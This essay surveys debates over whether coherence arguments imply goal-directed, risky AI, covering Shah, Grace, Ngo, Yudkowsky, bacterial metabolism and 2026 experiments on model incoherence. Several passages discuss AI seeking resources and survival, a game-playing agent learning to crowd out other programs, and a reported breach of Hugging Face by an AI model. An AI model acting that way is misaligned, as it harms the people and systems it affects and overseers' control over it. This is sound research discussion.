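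In the discussion of her AI Impacts essay, Grace then suggested separating two steps. The first goes from being intelligent to having weak goals, and the second from weak goals to strong ones. Coherence arguments concern the second step, in which an agent that twitches from flickering, conflicting urges might come to pursue some of them more systematically. Shah agreed and said he had wanted to draw attention to the first step as a relatively weak part of the case for AI risk.

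They also agreed that little was known about the second step. Grace pictured a range from no goals to very strong ones, with a force pulling agents towards the strong end. She thought the force probably doesn't act on an agent with no goals. It might become substantial as soon as an agent has any, or stay weak until the agent is close to the strong end. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page that Grace wrote after the exchange, describes a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in systems that are already minimally goal-directed.

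A commenter under Shah's 2018 post had suggested that the second step might happen because a goal-directed part of an AI will tend to purge the rest. Shah thought this seemed right, but said that a proof would need some assumption about the rest. Another commenter thought the change might come when an AI builds a successor, since an AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection.

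### Health points

Ngo thought that Grace had missed his main concern. He said he didn't know what it meant to claim that weakly goal-directed agents have reason to become expected utility maximisers, and he doubted that anyone else did. He didn't regard the claim as false.

Shah had shown that a definition of maximising based purely on behaviour applies to every agent. Grace's answer relies on internal preferences, but she doesn't define them. In a footnote she suggests that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This also defines preferences by behaviour, so Ngo thought Shah's criticism still applied. He sympathised with Grace, because cognitive science doesn't yet offer anything better.

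Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take too much damage, so they must have something like health points, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows what those points are or that the theorems apply to people. Ngo thought that replacing "goal-directedness" with "expected utility maximisation" similarly hides a confusion behind mathematics and makes the arguments look stronger than they are.

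Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, loved the analogy but drew the opposite lesson from it. He imagined someone proving that the best way to decide which patients to treat first, or who should take on a dangerous job, involves giving each person a number of health points. People would very probably die when their points reached zero, and a bullet in the thigh would take about five points from anyone. This discovery would be a huge advance in medicine, even though it takes the ordinary idea of damage for granted.

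Ngo agreed that it would be great if health points helped doctors set priorities, and compared this to the way economists use utilities. But a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be in trouble, because a liver works through cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, and health points aren't well defined at that level. He thought people who design AI by reasoning about its utility function make the same mistake. To understand an AI's goals, they would need to understand concepts, instincts and desires, and the role each plays in its overall thinking.

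Adam Shimi, who was also working on how to define goal-directedness, expected that researchers could find a middle way by using what they know about cognition to restrict the set of utility functions, excluding any that encode one exact trajectory. Dai's grouping of outcomes is a similar restriction, though it is based on what optimisation processes detect rather than on how minds work. Ngo was sceptical because symbolic AI had spent decades trying to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms and had failed badly, but he called this a loose analogy, not a decisive objection.

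The liver example limits how much the theorems can help designers, but it leaves Grace's argument about selection mostly intact. Long before doctors knew what cells were, they knew that people with certain symptoms tended to die. Similarly, someone might predict that competition will favour less wasteful agents without knowing what a preference is inside a neural network, though they would still need some way to recognise waste.

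### The exchange in 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the question in the second half of 2026, commenting under Shah's post that the post seemed to "completely miss how the actual argument works". He began with a money pump like the taxi loop, in which an agent trades fruit in a circle and loses a penny at each step. In practice, he argued, strategies that run in circles will score poorly in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes. Evolution penalises them too, which is why most animals behave from day to day as if they had ranked their desires.

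An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky thought that training would "crush out" this preference and any similar one for wasting energy. He added that this was why AI models had been coherent enough to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered the incident in July.

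One commenter replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that the argument has to supply. The second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and survival. Shah's point was that the first part can't be skipped, and Yudkowsky had now given a reason for it, which is that developers train AI on outcomes. The commenter considered this a perfectly valid argument. Developers were already training AI this way, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether the AI's answer is right. But the commenter thought Yudkowsky's earlier writings had tended to assume the first part without argument.

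This seems the right way to divide the question. Training removes a circular preference only if going in circles lowers the grade. It has no direct effect on preferences that don't affect the grade, and which preferences those are depends on what the developers chose to measure.

Chess programs show how narrow the effect can be. A commenter had pointed out years earlier that they became superhuman without trying to shut down other programs to free up computing power. Another commenter described how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, might learn to do so. A search that considers many moves can fill a computer's memory, and the operating system may then kill other programs. If this happened often enough during training, AlphaZero might learn to search widely early in a game and then use the extra memory to play better, without representing the other programs at all. The first commenter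 took this to mean that safety depends on details such as memory management, which a programmer would not be led to check by any theorem about utility maximisers.

Much of the 2026 discussion was about the title of Shah's post. In 2021, a commenter on Grace's essay had suggested that "entail" would be clearer than "imply", because people often use "imply" to mean that something is likely, and the title of Shah's post now uses "entail". One participant in 2026 still thought that the title was false and had misled many people, though the post made a sound point about world-states and histories. This participant considered "coherence arguments" the best available name for a wide family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training. Shah had accepted that reward maximisation causes problems of its own, and current training comes close to it.

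The commenter who had divided the argument in two defended the title, arguing that people had always used "coherence arguments" for the claim that agents that are good at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers. In the commenter's view, whether developers will train such agents is a separate question, which requires a forecast about developers. Shah had once suggested a way around the dispute. He accepted that maximising expected utility is not an empty idea if one specifies everything a system would do in other circumstances, and said that in that case he would retitle the post "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk".

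The defender of the title also gave an example to show how much depends on caring about outcomes. In a pretend stock market, a class of teenagers might not care about ending up with lots of fake money but love making the prices show funny numbers such as 69 and 666. Nobody would take the obvious chances to profit. The other participant answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to whoever followed a more coherent strategy. This is Grace's third route, and it requires at least one student who wants to keep the money. The defender replied that the dispute is about whether AI agents will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

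## Predictions and measurements: the 2021 debate and later work on goal-directedness

If expected utility describes how capable agents work, it should help people predict what such agents will do. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in text conversations in September 2021, which appeared online late that year. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, moderated.

Ngo came to the conversations worried about powerful abstractions. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could become far more capable by repeatedly improving itself, but deep learning then produced very capable systems without this process. Yudkowsky replied that his argument was about what happens once an AI gets far enough, and that it still held even though other things had happened first. Ngo answered that the argument had relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. He said another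 surprise could similarly make Yudkowsky's claims about agents that plan towards outcomes less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that such premises should be stated, but he saw no reason to expect a surprise that would affect those claims.

### Expected utility as a deep theory

Ngo then asked what a utility function is defined over, for instance in a human. Yudkowsky doubted that he could convey the idea with a definition. As an exercise, he suggested taking agents whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, working out how to pump money from them, and repeating this a few dozen times. He described an agent as wanting some aspects of outcomes more than others, taking some paths through time more seriously than others, and combining the two weightings to allocate its limited resources, which is a broader idea than a person putting numbers on outcomes.

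Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. Yudkowsky replied that honour might help steer the agent towards some destination, whether or not the agent thinks of it that way. Ngo pointed out that people don't usually experience their instinct against killing as a means to anything. Yudkowsky took this to show only that people have limited insight into their own structure. His reply makes the theory very broad, because nearly any moral rule can count as part of a plan if an observer may supply the destination. Ngo had objected to this kind of freedom in 2019.

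Yudkowsky thought the theory was deep because the pattern behind it is simple. He argued that the structure that explains why the brain works is much smaller than the brain itself, so it can carry over to situations very unlike the ones that shaped it. His evidence was the Apollo programme, in which humans went to the moon although they had evolved to run around the savanna.

Ngo wanted predictions made before the evidence was available. Yudkowsky replied that there are few, because people usually know the predicted facts already from common sense. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. This impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, but organisms could just as easily have evolved to want to roll down hills. He did offer one forecast about AI, that a large neural network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to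 weigh outcomes and paths and multiply the weights to choose between conflicting plans, "by default, usually, roughly".

This did not satisfy Ngo. Evolution also explains familiar facts, but people have used it to make many new predictions, and he expected the same of any theory that deep. People often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions but had to reason without them, like someone lost in a forest trying to work out which way is north. He added that he would speak with much more confidence if this were thermodynamics.

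Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what should count as a prediction. Ngo said probability theory had made novel predictions through the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many random quantities behave. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory. He thought that was too easy, and that it had little to do with whether such calculations appear inside advanced AI. His objection seems right, and it applies to the central limit theorem too, because a theory can have many uses in mathematics and engineering without describing the agents that training produces.

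### Bacteria and wasted energy

In the comments, John Wentworth predicted that when a bacterium can convert resource A into B and also B into A, it will suppress one of the two routes, because running both at once wastes energy. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources, and can often convert one into another along several routes. Either direction can be useful at different times.

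The general version assigns a value v to every substance in the cell's metabolism, and predicts that the cell will suppress any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. Suppose that turning A into B uses up a unit of energy E, which the cell doesn't get back when B turns into A. If the cell runs both reactions, the values must satisfy

- v(B) ≥ v(A) + v(E)
- v(A) ≥ v(B)

Together these require v(E) ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything to the cell. This is the taxi loop with energy in place of money. Wentworth extended the idea to resources that an organism stores, such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might later face, with consistent weights across resources.

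He had seen no experimental results on this, so he counted these as advance predictions. He also expected exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a signal, and his simple model doesn't include the value of information. If the prediction failed, he said, biologists would most likely have found the organism doing something useful that nobody had understood yet.

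One commenter objected that this lets the theory survive any result. Wentworth replied that the fallback can fail too, because it would count heavily against expected utility theory if biologists examined the anomaly and found nothing new. Another commenter compared this to physics, where someone who sees an engine beat the theoretical limit on efficiency will first look for a hidden source of energy. The comparison only partly helps, because physicists can account for energy precisely, whereas a biologist who looks hard enough for some benefit to a cell will often find a candidate.

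Ngo raised a similar problem with broad theories in general. For example, someone who sees advanced AI as the next stage of capitalism can also reinterpret most counterexamples to fit that view. He accepted that utility theory is a useful lens, but thought Yudkowsky needed it to be much more fundamental. Yudkowsky might be entitled to trust his own intuitions, but outsiders without time to absorb them need other evidence that those intuitions are accurate.

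Wentworth's prediction is substantive because he says in advance which resources matter. If it held, it would support the claim that selection removes waste, at least inside cells. It would not show that a bacterium has goals extending far into the future, or that an AI will have them.

### What Ngo put in place of utility functions

Ngo had already begun to describe goals in another way in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a series of essays. There he broke agency down into six traits: an agent understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, judges them by their outcomes, takes distant effects into account, is internally unified behind the plan it chooses (which he called "coherence"), and adapts when circumstances change. A system can have each trait to a different degree.

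This is why Ngo told Yudkowsky, in the first of their 2021 conversations, that AI could become more intelligent than humans while being less agentic. Yudkowsky compared this to trying to build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Ngo thought intelligence and agency were easier to separate than that, because people train AI very differently from the way evolution shaped humans. In a later write-up, he described a continuous range from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He expected AI to surpass humans at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while falling well short of full generality. He thought most of the catastrophic risk came from open-ended reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues long-term results in a rich environment. Yudkowsky also thought an AI might prove a famous theorem before any catastrophe, so success in mathematics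 is little evidence for one view over the other.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, treats a goal as a network's internal representation of some kind of outcome, which the network uses to choose between plans. The danger is that training may produce unintended goals that continue to guide the network in new situations. Researchers could in principle look for such representations, whereas a utility function fitted to past behaviour need not correspond to anything inside the network.

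In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), Ngo moved further from the picture of a single maximiser. He explored the idea that an agent is a coalition of smaller agents, with their own beliefs and goals, that have found ways to cooperate. On this view, the parts have to achieve coherence, and may do so only partly. He presented this as a research direction, not a finished theory.

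### Coherence in toy worlds

Ngo also co-wrote *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), a post that develops a measure of coherence by comparing two ways of producing a policy. The first is to draw a reward function at random and take a policy that is optimal for it, and the second is to draw a policy at random. The measure treats a policy as coherent to the extent that the first method is more likely than the second to have produced it.

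In an invented example, an agent moves between two rooms and can stay or switch at each step without penalty. It has four possible policies: stay wherever it is, always switch, settle in room A, or settle in room B. If each room gets a random reward, one room will almost certainly be better, and the best policy is to settle there. The first method therefore produces each settling policy half the time and never produces the others. The second method produces each of the four policies a quarter of the time. The ratio is therefore 2 for the settling policies and 0 for the other two.

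In the post, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart in small deterministic worlds. How often a policy stayed in the same state helped predict its coherence, and coherent policies tended to keep their options open and head for areas with high rewards. This sense of coherence is non-trivial, but it depends on the choices that Ngo had said the theorems leave open. The researchers decide what the states are and which reward functions are likely, and they need to know what the agent would do in every state.

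### The stated preferences of language models

Researchers can also ask language models to choose between hypothetical outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes described in text. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some spread to allow for noisy answers.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. Random pairwise choices among three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the estimated rate in the largest models was below 1%. The value these models placed on a lottery was also closer to its expected utility.

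This is coherence in roughly the VNM sense, and it gives some support to Yudkowsky's forecast about large networks. It doesn't contradict Ngo, because his doubts were about behaviour over time, and a model's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what it does in a long task. Because the model has to pick one of two options, the experiment is also poorly suited to finding the preferential gaps that interest Thornley. The researchers chose the 500 outcomes and described them in terms that matter to humans, so they had already made much of the judgement that Ngo said an observer has to make.

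### The "hot mess" experiments

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, reports a larger set of experiments on how AI systems fail. It came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The paper examines whether capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. This is close to the question behind Ngo's post, but the paper builds on a 2023 post by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who surveyed experts and found that they judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent.

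The team gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a model writes a program 30 times and a test checks each version. If every version fails, the error is all bias and the error-incoherence is 0. If half fail, it is 0.5. If only three fail, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.9. On a single pass-or-fail test, the score equals the share of attempts that succeed, so a model that rarely fails gets a high score for incoherence. Over a whole benchmark, the score depends on whether failures are concentrated on the same questions or spread across many.

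The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions about topics like their own survival. For most tasks, the team collected 30 attempts per question.

The clearest result was that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because error-incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to think for longer than its own median on a question. Instructing models to reason more had a much smaller effect, and usually lowered error-incoherence. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, which for o4-mini fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging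 is hard to use when an AI acts in the world and can't undo each attempt.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

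They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. For example, an AI running a nuclear power plant might get distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown. They made an exception for goals that developers train for by mistake, which a more capable model may pursue very consistently. They did not think their tasks had this problem to any meaningful extent. The results therefore have little bearing on Yudkowsky's 2026 argument from reinforcement learning, in which the main danger comes from what developers reward.

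### The dispute over the results

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post from February 2026, accused *The Hot Mess of AI* of switching between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherent". Under the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias is almost perfectly incoherent, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal.

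The critique also argued that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. It objected to using the imitation optimisers as evidence about misaligned AI, since the small networks were heavily biased because they lacked ability, rather than because they were pursuing a different goal.

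One author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team revised its text to say "error-incoherence", and its blog post now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. Another author apologised for the hurried blog post but defended the research. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error, but not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so progress on long tasks doesn't show what the remaining failures will look like. He also thought that a model with almost no bias would be safer, since any unintended goal would vary from one run to the next. He expected measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments would.

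This criticism weakens the finding about length less than the claims about size, though the finding's interpretation is open. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the conclusion, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the particular models could explain the same results. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

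The measure has a more basic limit as a test of Ngo's claim. The researchers decide what the right answer is, so they don't have to infer the model's goal. This avoids the difficulty Ngo described, but a low score then doesn't reveal a goal, since a model may repeat a mistake because it misunderstands the question. Shah's twitching robot would look incoherent by this measure if it failed a task, because it does something different each time, even though no money pump works on it.

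The debate over the paper led some commenters to distinguish senses of "coherence" that earlier discussions had often conflated. One suggested "relative coherence" for how well an agent coordinates the parts it has, and "absolute coherence" for its ability to combine many parts. Google, for example, may coordinate its parts less well than it did with ten employees, but it can do far more. Another commenter thought coherence was a property of tasks more than of minds, because any process that completes a long, complicated project has to keep its actions directed at the same goal, and said AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can do this. A third added that an agent may sensibly leave some of its internal conflicts unresolved if the effort of fixing them would outweigh the benefit, and that it could still overpower a weaker but more coherent rival.
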